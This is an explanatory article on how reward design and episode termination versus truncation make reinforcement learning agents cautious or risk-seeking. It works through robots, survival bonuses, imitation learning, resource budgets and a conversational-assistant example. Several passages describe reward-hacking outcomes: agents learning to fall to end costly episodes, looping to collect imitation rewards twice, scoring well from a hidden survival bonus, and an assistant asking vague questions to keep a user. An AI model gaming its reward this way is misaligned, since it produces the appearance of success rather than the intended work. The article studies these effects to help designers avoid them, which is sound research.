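# How reward and episode termination shape risk attitudes in reinforcement learning agents

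## Rewards, episode endings and risk attitudes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn it as much of a numerical signal, called the reward, as possible. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots, and to refine language models after their initial training. The usual objective is to maximise the expected total reward, which is an average over possible outcomes, regardless of how widely those outcomes vary. Economists call a decision-maker with this objective risk-neutral.

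Agents with that objective nevertheless turn down some gambles with a good average payoff and take others with a poor one, when the payoff is measured in money, energy or points. Two of the task designer's choices explain much of this behaviour: what earns reward, and what happens when a run ends. For example, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that when an agent has to stop once its resources run out, an objective they describe as "ostensibly risk neutral" produces caution in some situations and gambling in others. The energy budget rule, a parallel theory in behavioural ecology, predicts that a foraging animal gambles on variable food when its expected reserves are less than it needs to survive.

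### A robot that collects cans

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, introduces the vocabulary with an office robot that picks up empty soda cans. The agent is the part of the robot's control system that makes the high-level decisions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, which here is just whether the battery charge is high or low. It then picks an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the charge is low, go back to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

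Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, including the calculation of the reward and, for a robot, its own motors and battery.

The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an ending, after which the agent starts afresh. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t onwards is

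G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

If an agent collects one can per step for three steps and the episode then ends, its return is 3 without discounting and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with γ = 0.9. If it collects a can at every step forever, its return with γ = 0.9 is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, points out that the discount factor can be read as a probability. Discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if it had about ten steps left.

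Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can produce many different returns from the same state. The value of a state is the expected return, which is the average of these possible returns. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the fact that the value of the current state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

In a modified version of the textbook task, the battery charge always stays low. Waiting brings one can per step. Searching brings two cans with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, it finds no cans and flattens the battery, which ends the episode without a penalty. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10, searching once and then waiting is worth 0.8 × (2 + 0.9 × 10) = 8.8, and searching at every step is worth only about 5.7. So the agent waits, even though a search brings 1.6 cans on average.

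If a technician instead returns the robot to work at the same low charge one step after any failure, searching at every step is worth 1.6/(1 − 0.9) = 16, and the agent searches. The cans and the odds are the same in both versions, which differ only in whether a flat battery cuts off later rewards.

### Termination and truncation

A flat battery in the first version is a termination. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter that contains the can-collecting robot, Sutton and Barto treat such an ending as entry into a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward, so its value is zero. Truncation is an ending that comes from outside the task. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe the most common case, a time limit, where the experimenters stop an episode that could have continued. (Gymnasium is a widely used software library that connects learning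 algorithms to tasks.) After a truncation, the algorithm still counts the value of the state the agent had reached.

The difference enters through the learning target. Many algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means that they use one estimate to improve another. After each step they move their estimate for the old state towards a target, built from the reward r that has just arrived and the current estimate V of the next state's value:

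- after termination, target = r
- after truncation, or after any ordinary step, target = r + γV

If a time limit interrupts the robot that waits for ever, the correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but if the software records the time-out as a termination, the target is 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same state then receives different targets depending on whether the time limit is reached, and the estimate drifts to an inaccurate average of the two.

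This was a common mistake. Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, reported both kinds of ending with a single signal, "done", and kept the cause in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known algorithm, handled the distinction correctly. The library now sends two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and the foundation's *Handling Time Limits* recommends that the line of code that switches off the future value depend only on "terminated".

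When a time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a fixed number of moves, reaching it counts as termination rather than truncation. To play well, the agent then needs to know how much time remains.

Whether a designer ends an episode by termination or truncation affects how carefully the agent behaves. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the last lap ends in termination, the car loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a wall. If it ends in truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. Pardo and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. When they treated a 300-step limit as a termination and included the remaining time in the robot's inputs, it learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". When they treated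 time-outs as truncations, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

In a toy problem from the same paper, a deadline produces something closer to a gamble. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and the agent gets a reward only for reaching the exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car up one place half the time. Overtaking moves it up 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a collision that ends the episode. With plenty of time left, staying in the queue almost always gets the car to the exit. With nine steps left and nine places to go, overtaking at every step succeeds with probability 0.8⁹, about 13%, against 0.2% for staying in the queue. Agents that could observe the remaining time learned to vary their mix of safe and dangerous moves according to that time and their position. Agents without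 this information settled on fixed mixes, which differed between training runs.

### Measuring an attitude to risk

Words like "cautious" are too vague for comparing agents. The usual measure is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as a given gamble. An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is lower than the gamble's average payoff, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if its certainty equivalent is higher.

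Suppose the value of money is its square root, and a gamble pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. The average payoff is 50. The average value is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, which is also the value of a sure 25, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is 25, half the average payoff. This gap comes entirely from the shape of the value curve, which flattens as money increases, so the step from 50 to 100 adds less value than the step from 0 to 50. The calculation includes no separate dislike of risk.

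By Jensen's inequality, for any concave curve, meaning one that flattens in this way, the average of the values is never greater than the value of the average. The inequality is reversed for a convex curve, which steepens, and the two quantities are always equal for a straight line. If value were the square of money, for example, the same coin flip would be as good as a sure payment of about 71. The curve matters less when the outcomes are close together. With square-root value, an even chance of 40 or 60 has a certainty equivalent of 49.5, only slightly below its average of 50.

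Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also define a learning agent's risk attitude by the curvature of its valuation. They call an agent with a concave valuation risk-averse because it values splitting resources between two uncertain options more than the average of the two separately, and so it diversifies. They call an agent with a convex valuation risk-seeking.

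### Risk-neutral in which quantity?

A standard agent maximises expected return, so its certainty equivalent for a gamble over returns is the average return, which makes it risk-neutral in return. But the people who deploy it usually care about money, energy or points, and return is often a nonlinear function of these. The agent can then be risk-averse or risk-seeking in money, energy or points while still maximising expected return.

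Even a simple task can make the can-collecting robot risk-averse. Suppose each unit of charge powers one step, each step brings in one can, and the episode terminates when the charge runs out. With γ = 0.9, a charge of c units is worth 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(c−1) = 10 × (1 − 0.9^c). Ten units are worth 6.5 and twenty are worth 8.8, so the second ten add far less than the first. If the robot can choose between ten units for certain and a coin flip between none and twenty, it takes the ten, because the coin flip is worth only 4.4, the same as a certain 5.5 units. The robot is therefore risk-averse in charge even though it is risk-neutral in return. With γ = 1, value is linear in charge and the risk aversion disappears.

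The curve can just as easily bend the other way. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for making a delivery to a depot fifteen steps away. Ten units of charge are worthless because they won't get it there, while the coin flip gives it an even chance of arriving, so the agent chooses the coin flip.

In the earlier choice between waiting and searching, the robot waits to avoid the ending that comes with a bad search outcome. Waiting gives up 0.6 of a can on average at each step, but the robot is not risk-averse in cans, because it would search if a search brought either two cans or none and never endangered the battery. Curved value and endings that leave the agent worse off often occur together, but they are different mechanisms, and removing one may leave the other in place.

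So a statement that an agent is risk-averse is incomplete until it names a quantity, and published work often doesn't name one. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk in that literature. Authors also use the labels differently. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, for example, call an agent risk-averse when it picks the action with the best chance of survival, and they note that this does not match the definition based on curvature.

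### Attitudes that designers build in

The attitudes above are induced by the task, so changing the rewards or endings can remove them. Designers can also write a risk attitude into the objective. One old method, exponential utility, replaces the average return with (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], where E is the average over outcomes. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking, and that for bell-shaped returns the formula reduces to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Another method maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes as the expected return over the worst fraction α of runs, equal to the ordinary expectation when α = 1. For an even chance of a return of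 0 or 100, a standard agent's certainty equivalent is 50. With exponential utility at β = −0.02 it is about 28, and with the average of the worst half it is 0. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) distinguishes static versions, which apply the risk measure once to the total return, from dynamic ones, which apply it again at every step. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents the first methods for exponential utility with discounting that are in the style of Q-learning, a standard way of learning the value of actions.

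In principle, a simple test separates the two sources. The agent chooses between two actions that both end the episode at once, one with a reward of 50 and the other with an even chance of 0 or 100. If its risk attitudes are purely induced, it is indifferent, because the gamble is over return itself and both actions have an expected return of 50. If its objective contains exponential utility with a negative β, it takes the 50. In practice, a trained agent has only estimates of these values, and errors in them can make it prefer one action even when its objective is risk-neutral and its task induces no risk attitude.

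## Rewards for staying in the episode

When an episode terminates, the learning algorithm treats all later reward as zero. Few designers think of this zero as a choice, but it determines how ending the episode compares with continuing. The agent has a reason to prolong the episode if further steps bring positive reward, and to end it as soon as possible if they bring negative reward. In the second case, a walking robot may learn to fall over if that ends the episode.

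### What a hazard does to value

Suppose an agent earns the same reward r at every step, and the episode terminates after each step with probability h. This probability is the hazard. The value V of being in the episode is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of whatever follows, which is V again with probability 1 − h and zero with probability h:

V = r + γ × [(1 − h) × V + h × 0]

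Collecting the terms in V gives

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

The hazard affects the value of a state only through the product γ(1 − h), so a constant hazard acts like extra discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% hazard values its situation exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9801 and no hazard does. It plans as if it had about 50 steps left instead of 100. Unlike the discount factor, however, the hazard is something the agent can reduce, for example by walking more slowly.

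Suppose a simulated walking robot with γ = 0.99 can choose between two gaits. The safe gait gives a reward of 1 per step and never leads to a fall, so its value is 1/0.01 = 100. The fast gait gives 1.5 per step, but on each step the robot has a 1% chance of falling, which ends the episode. Its value is 1.5/0.0199 = 75.4. The agent therefore chooses the safe gait, even though it gives 0.5 less reward per step.

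### The price of risk

How much extra pay would change the agent's mind? Compare two actions for a single step. One pays r with hazard h, and the other pays r + b with hazard h + d. If V is the value of continuing, meaning the value of the next state when the episode survives, the two actions are worth

- r + γ(1 − h)V
- r + b + γ(1 − h − d)V

The second is at least as good when b ≥ d × γ × V, so d × γ × V is the smallest extra reward that justifies the extra hazard. The same test applies to a permanent switch from one gait to another, with V as the value of the current gait.

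For the robot on the safe gait, raising the chance of termination by one percentage point lowers the expected return by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 per step. The fast gait adds only 0.5 in reward per step, so the agent keeps the safe gait.

The discount factor strongly affects how much extra reward the agent needs to choose the riskier gait. With γ = 0.9, the safe gait is worth 10, the required extra reward drops to 0.09, and the agent runs. With γ = 0.999, the required extra reward is about 10. Without discounting, V = r/h and the condition becomes b/r ≥ d/h, so the agent accepts double the hazard only if the reward at least doubles. If a hazard-free option with positive reward exists, an undiscounted agent in an endless task refuses every permanent increase in hazard, whatever the reward.

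Like the can-collecting robot that waits, the walking robot is careful while remaining risk-neutral in return.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The price of risk depends on V, and V depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the difference in pay between the two gaits at 0.5, but it changes their values:

| Added to every reward | Value of safe gait | Value of fast gait | Choice |
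|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 25.1 | fast |
| 0 | 100 | 75.4 | safe |
| +1 | 200 | 125.6 | safe |

Adding 1 to the reward for each step widens the safe gait's lead over the fast gait from 24.6 to 74.4. The fast gait becomes the better choice once the designer subtracts about half a point. If the designer subtracts 1, the safe gait earns nothing, so an agent using it loses no future reward by falling. If the designer subtracts 2, the safe gait is worth −100 and the fast gait −25.1, so the agent does best by falling at once. It would then give up reward to make the episode more likely to end.

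Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in an endless task, because it raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ) and leaves their ranking unchanged. In an episode of T steps, it adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an episode of 10 steps gains 9.6 and one of 1,000 steps gains almost 100. A positive constant therefore favors longer episodes, and a negative one favors shorter ones. In episodic tasks, adding a constant is harmless only when no policy can alter how long the episode lasts. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is always harmless, because the value after termination stays at zero.

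Applying the same shift after the episode ends fixes the problem. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward and also assigns a reward of −1 to every step after termination, forever, the terminal state is worth −100 instead of 0. The safe gait is then worth 0 and the fast gait −24.6, so the safe gait leads by 24.6, as it did originally.

A survival bonus, a constant positive reward for every step on which the episode continues, changes the best policy in exactly the same way as a negative value for the terminal state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a terminal value of −100 and no bonus.

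### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards to guide learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions keep the best policy the same. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure progress towards a goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

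F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, these extra rewards cancel except at the two ends, and their discounted sum is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Every policy starts from the same state, so the Φ(first state) term doesn't affect how policies rank. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the other term goes to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other transformation, apart from positive linear ones, can make the best policy suboptimal in some task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this with the qualification that the potential form is necessary only when the designer can assume nothing further about the task's transitions or rewards.

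Potential-based reward shaping can change which policy is best in an episode of finite length, because the potential of the last state remains in the return. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract its potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped returns without discounting are 1,000 and 110, so the agent heads for the wrong goal. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes the problem.

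Fixed-length training episodes create a similar problem. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that researchers commonly split training into such episodes, which may end in a state with any potential. Its method deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at terminal states, giving up the guarantee in order to learn faster. If a time-out is treated as a truncation, the leftover potential cancels out, because shaping lowers the final state's value by exactly that state's potential.

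A survival bonus fits this scheme too. If every non-terminal state has potential −c/(1 − γ), each ordinary move earns an extra c. But a terminal state must have potential zero, so the final move must earn an extra c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot would receive an extra reward of 100 for the step on which it falls. The bonus would leave the best policy unchanged only if it included this final reward, which designers omit because they want the agent to avoid falling.

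### Bonuses and penalties in practice

Physical tasks often have negative rewards because designers penalize effort or distance from a target. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows how ending episodes early interacts with such penalties. Its simplest test was an upright pendulum, with a penalty at each step equal to the squared angle from vertical plus the squared torque. The controller had one parameter, θ, and applied a torque of θ times the angle. The best value was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. Without early endings, there was also a false optimum near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller applies no torque.

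Ending the episode whenever the pendulum tilted too far removed the hanging solution but produced a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller drives the pendulum over the limit to stop the costs. An "alive bonus" on every non-terminal step fixed this, and the paper also recommends a penalty on the terminal step. Converting each cost x into a reward e^(−x), which is always positive, also fixed it but slowed optimisation in some tests.

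A termination penalty raises the expected loss from taking a risk. If ending the episode is worth −P instead of 0, that loss becomes d × γ × (V + P). In the walking example with 1 subtracted from every reward, the penalty must exceed about 50.5 for the agent to return to the safe gait.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses such endings to enforce safety rules. Training episodes stop as soon as the agent breaks a constraint, for example by entering lava. The paper proves that if the reward on termination is low enough, the best policy overall is also the best one that obeys the constraint. The setting is deterministic, with a fixed number of steps. Where chance plays a part, even careful behaviour may carry some risk, and a finite penalty discourages further risk without forbidding it. Sun and colleagues also found that an agent whose episodes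 keep stopping early learns more slowly because it sees only a small part of the environment, and they had to modify the learning algorithm to compensate.

The size of a survival bonus matters as well as its sign. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, on top of rewards for moving forward and penalties for effort and unnecessary collisions. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested all the policies without the bonus to make the scores comparable. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. With no bonus, training tended to settle on falling forward, and with a bonus of 5, the walker balanced and never took a step.

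Their discount factor was 0.99, so the three bonuses are equivalent to penalties of 0, 100 and 500 for a fall. These penalties alone don't explain why the walker stood still, because a policy that walked without falling would collect both the bonus and the reward for progress. Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima, where training gets stuck because every small change to the policy lowers the return. The walker may get stuck standing because its first attempts at walking risk a fall. Suppose a clumsy first step raises the chance of a fall by one percentage point. Counting only the future bonuses the walker would expect to collect by standing, the step must earn an extra 0.99 to make up for the risk when the bonus is 1, and an extra 4.95 when it is 5. With the larger bonus, practice loses more reward than it gains, even though skilled walking would be safe.

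The choice of controls can make this trap worse. When Reda and colleagues let the policy choose target joint angles instead of torques, it could keep the walker upright and collect the bonus by holding those angles constant. They avoided this by first training from a wide range of starting postures, then returning to the usual one once the walker had learned a basic gait.

Survival bonuses are still used to train controllers for current robots. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, trained walking controllers for three humanoids, Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 and Atlas D1 and the Unitree G1. In the first stage, a controller learns to copy recorded human movement. Its reward combines a term for accurate copying, a term for smooth and feasible motion, and a constant positive reward at every step, which they describe as "discouraging premature termination". Episodes end early if the robot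 strays too far from the recording. A later stage trains the robot to follow steering commands. It keeps the constant reward, and episodes end if contact forces are excessive or the robot reaches a state it can't recover from.

A reward for survival can be zero or negative. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) set the reward at each step to the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step, which is zero when survival is certain and negative otherwise. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the probability of surviving every step, so an agent that maximises the sum pursues survival. In Yoshida's test, a battery-powered agent on a small grid was most likely to survive when its charge was 60 out of 100. Eating the wrong object halved its chance of surviving that step, giving a reward of about −0.69.

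The scheme depends on counting losses over a fixed number of steps. If death ended the count and was worth zero, the agent could stop its losses by dying early. The scheme also makes the agent risk-averse in the probability of survival, because the logarithm is concave. For example, the agent values an even chance of ending up with a 90% or a 10% probability of survival the same as a guaranteed 30% probability. It would therefore choose a guaranteed 40% over the gamble, even though the gamble gives it a 50% chance of surviving overall.

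### Time limits that count as endings

Software can also add a hazard that the task doesn't contain by recording a time-out as a termination. This creates the conflicting learning targets that Pardo and colleagues described, and the hazard formula gives a rough estimate of the harm.

Suppose the robot uses the safe gait in episodes of 200 steps and cannot observe the time. One step in every 200 then has a target of 1, and the rest have a target of 1 + 0.99V. If the estimate settles at the average, the time limit acts as a false hazard of 0.5%, and the safe gait appears to be worth 66.9 instead of 100. The estimated loss from an extra 1% of real hazard falls from 0.99 to 0.66. With episodes of 50 steps, the estimate drops to 33.6 and the loss to 0.33, so the robot switches to the fast gait. It then falls more often because its targets treat the time limit as a real termination.

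Negative rewards reverse the error. An agent that loses a point per step underestimates how much it will lose by continuing, so it has less reason to try to end the episode.

The correction is to treat the time-out as a truncation. Reda and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps and found significant improvements. The gains were largest for a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah", which reach the time limit more often than the other bodies. Pardo and colleagues had found the same with a different learning algorithm. By the averaging argument, a 1,000-step limit lowers the estimate only from 100 to 91, so the conflicting targets probably do some harm besides making the future look shorter.

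### When the agent learns its reward from examples

In all these cases, a designer could see the sign of the rewards by inspecting them. But in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, the sign can come from a formula chosen without considering how episodes end.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016, trains a classifier called the discriminator alongside the agent. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The agent's reward is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so both favor actions that look like the expert's. But when terminal states have a value of zero, the first formula includes a survival bonus and the second includes a penalty for every step.

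Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how strong the hidden bonus can be. They gave a simulated one-legged hopper the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. It saw no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. A researcher who saw only the score might have concluded that the agent had learned from the expert.

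The same formula works badly on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert who moves from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first move, collecting its reward twice. With γ = 0.99, this detour is unattractive only if the first move earns less than about 2% of what the final move earns. In their example, a fully trained discriminator gives the first move about 63% of the final move's reward. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a more general version of this result. Suppose the discriminator gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for other actions. If γ exceeds about 0.62, as nearly all practical discount factors do, an agent that can alternate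 between the two does better by looping forever than by finishing.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that, early in training, it biased agents towards ending the episode instead of imitating the expert. The discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert at that stage, so most rewards are negative, and ending the episode avoids them.

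The method that gives the paper its name drops the assumption that endings are worth zero. It treats what follows the ending as one more state, marked with an extra input, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. If that reward is a, the final step is worth r + γa/(1 − γ). An expert who finishes quickly spends a lot of time in this state, so the discriminator learns to reward being there. If falling ends the episode, an expert who never falls doesn't reach the state, and the discriminator learns to give it a low reward. In tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, the positive formula with endings fixed at zero failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. The new method learned quickly from demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

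The repair has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways, because all endings lead to the same extra state. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In Empty, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, lava as well as the goal ends the episode. The success rates, over 60 test runs for each entry, were:

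| Reward | Empty | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative: −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive: log D | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward after the ending | 100% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign: log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the learned reward, the agent succeeded in GoToDoor about as often as it would have by picking a door at random. Jena and colleagues conclude that the formula that can take either sign overcomes both biases. Their tests support this for tasks with a goal to reach, but they didn't test tasks where the aim is to keep going, and Kostrikov and colleagues saw the formula encourage quitting in those tasks. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the learned-reward method, with a different learning algorithm from the original.

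A bias of this kind can look like skill when it suits the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to expose it. In both, the agent can move between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early by entering a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An agent that stays or leaves regardless of reward does well on one task and badly on the other.

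Three publicly available implementations of GAIL were tested, with 15 training runs on each task. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. Although all three nominally used the same method, a benchmark that rewarded long episodes would have ranked them by the sign of their reward formula.

Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. It compared only stretches of equal length and ignored episode endings. In these two tasks, all such stretches earn the same total, so the comparisons contained no information about whether a step was good or bad. Each run therefore kept the reward set by its random starting values, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than chance.

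## Running out of resources

The walking robot's chance of falling depended only on its gait, but for many agents the chance of the episode ending also depends on the resources they have left. A loss that a trading program could absorb with a full account would wipe it out if the account were nearly empty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues worked out the best policy for an agent that maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. The agent has a budget of resources that rises and falls with outcomes, and the episode ends if the budget reaches zero. Under the best policy, the agent ignores risk when the budget is large. When the budget is small, it plays safe if many rounds remain and gambles if few do.

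### Losses that stop at zero

Each round's reward R is added to the budget b, except that the budget can't fall below zero:

b(t) = b(t−1) + max(−b(t−1), R)

When an agent with a budget of 1 incurs a loss of 10, its return therefore falls by only 1. This is called limited liability, a term from company law, where shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe the company's debts.

What the agent maximises is the sum of its clipped rewards, max(−b, R). Its value with budget b at round t is

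v(t, b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) × v(t+1, b′)

where the sum runs over every positive budget b′ that the agent might have after the round, and P(b′) is the probability of each.

Clipping shrinks large losses and leaves gains unchanged, so the expected clipped reward favors gambling. But a budget of zero adds nothing to the sum over future budgets, which gives the agent a reason to be cautious. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of that sum the agent would lose by running out.

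### The coin game

A small game from the same paper shows the effect of the horizon. The agent starts with a budget of 1 and in each round chooses between a silver coin, which always pays 1, and a golden coin, which pays 10 or costs 10 with equal probability. Play stops if the budget reaches zero. The golden coin's average payoff is 0, so an agent that had to cover its losses would never choose it.

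Backward induction finds the best plan by starting from the last round. With one round left and a budget b of 10 or less, the silver coin leaves b + 1 and the golden coin leaves (b + 10)/2 on average, because a loss leaves zero. The golden coin is better when b is below 8. So an agent with a budget of 1 flips the golden coin, which leaves 5.5 on average, while the silver coin leaves 2.

With three rounds left, the agent looks ahead from each possible first move:

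- If it takes the silver coin, it has 2 and two rounds left. The best it can then do is gamble once and take the silver coin once, in either order, for an expected 6.5.
- If it flips the golden coin and wins, it has 11 and two rounds left. Taking silver twice would give 13. Flipping the golden coin again leads to 21, which becomes 22 with a final silver coin, or to 1, which is worth 5.5 with a final gamble. The average is 13.75.
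- If it flips the golden coin and loses, it has nothing.

Gambling first is therefore worth half of 13.75, or 6.875, and beats 6.5. Repeating the calculation for longer games gives these expected final budgets, assuming the best possible play after the first round:

| Rounds | Golden coin first | Silver coin first | Silver coin throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.5 | 4 |
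| 5 | 7.72 | 7.63 | 6 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

In games of up to seven rounds, the best plan includes a gamble. In games of nine or more rounds, the agent takes the silver coin first, because an early loss would make it miss too many later rounds.

With one round left, the golden coin's certainty equivalent is 4.5, meaning that the agent values the coin as much as a sure gain of 4.5. The coin's average payoff is 0, so the agent is strongly risk-seeking in the stated payoff. With ten rounds left, the certainty equivalent is 0 and the agent is risk-neutral. It refuses the coin in the longer game only because silver's average payoff is 1 higher. The coin game therefore shows an agent that gambles with one round left but not with ten, but it can't show an agent sacrificing average reward for safety.

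The deadline matters here because it counts as a termination. In an endless version with discounting, the agent always takes the silver coin if γ is above 0.875, which corresponds to a horizon of eight steps.

### An assistant that may lose its user

The paper's main example does include costly caution. An AI assistant's budget is the satisfaction that its user has built up during a conversation, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one:

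| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average when clipped at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Without a budget limit, the moderate answer is best. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the extreme answer is best, because the assistant loses only 10 whether the nominal loss is 20 or 100. The two answers then differ only in how often they go wrong, and the extreme answer goes wrong half as often. In the last round, the extreme answer remains best until the budget reaches 50, where its 5% chance of losing everything lowers its average to 7, the same as the moderate answer's.

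If enough of the conversation remains, an assistant with a small budget asks for more detail instead of giving a risky answer. Starting from 10, it needs 21 to survive a moderate answer that goes badly. It can get there safely by asking eleven times, or in two rounds by giving one extreme answer and asking once, with a 5% risk of losing the user. The safe route takes nine more rounds, so the assistant forgoes about 7 for each, or 63 in total. The quick route loses, on average, 5% of everything the assistant would earn later. At about 7 per round, that loss reaches 63 when roughly 180 rounds remain. This estimate ignores later risks of losing the user, but it fits the full calculation by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which the assistant stops giving the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

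An assistant that could earn 7 per round instead asks vague questions for 1, to avoid ending a long conversation early. The same pattern appeared in a randomly generated problem with ten actions and outcomes between −20 and 20. At low budgets, clipping let the agent collect more per round than the best action's true average when the horizon was very short, but the agent collected less than that average when the horizon was long.

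### Conditions for caution and for gambling

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. The simplest concerns large budgets. If n rounds remain and no round can add or subtract more than L, an agent with a budget of at least n × L can't be ruined before the end, so it picks the action with the highest average reward, as if there were no budget. A budget of n × L is sufficient, but the agent often needs far less.

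For small budgets, let β be the safest action's smallest lead over any other action in the chance of surviving the next round. Let ε be the most clipped reward that the agent gives up by choosing it, and let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest values that a surviving agent could have in the next round. The agent chooses the safest action if

β × v_max ≥ ε + (v_max − v_min)

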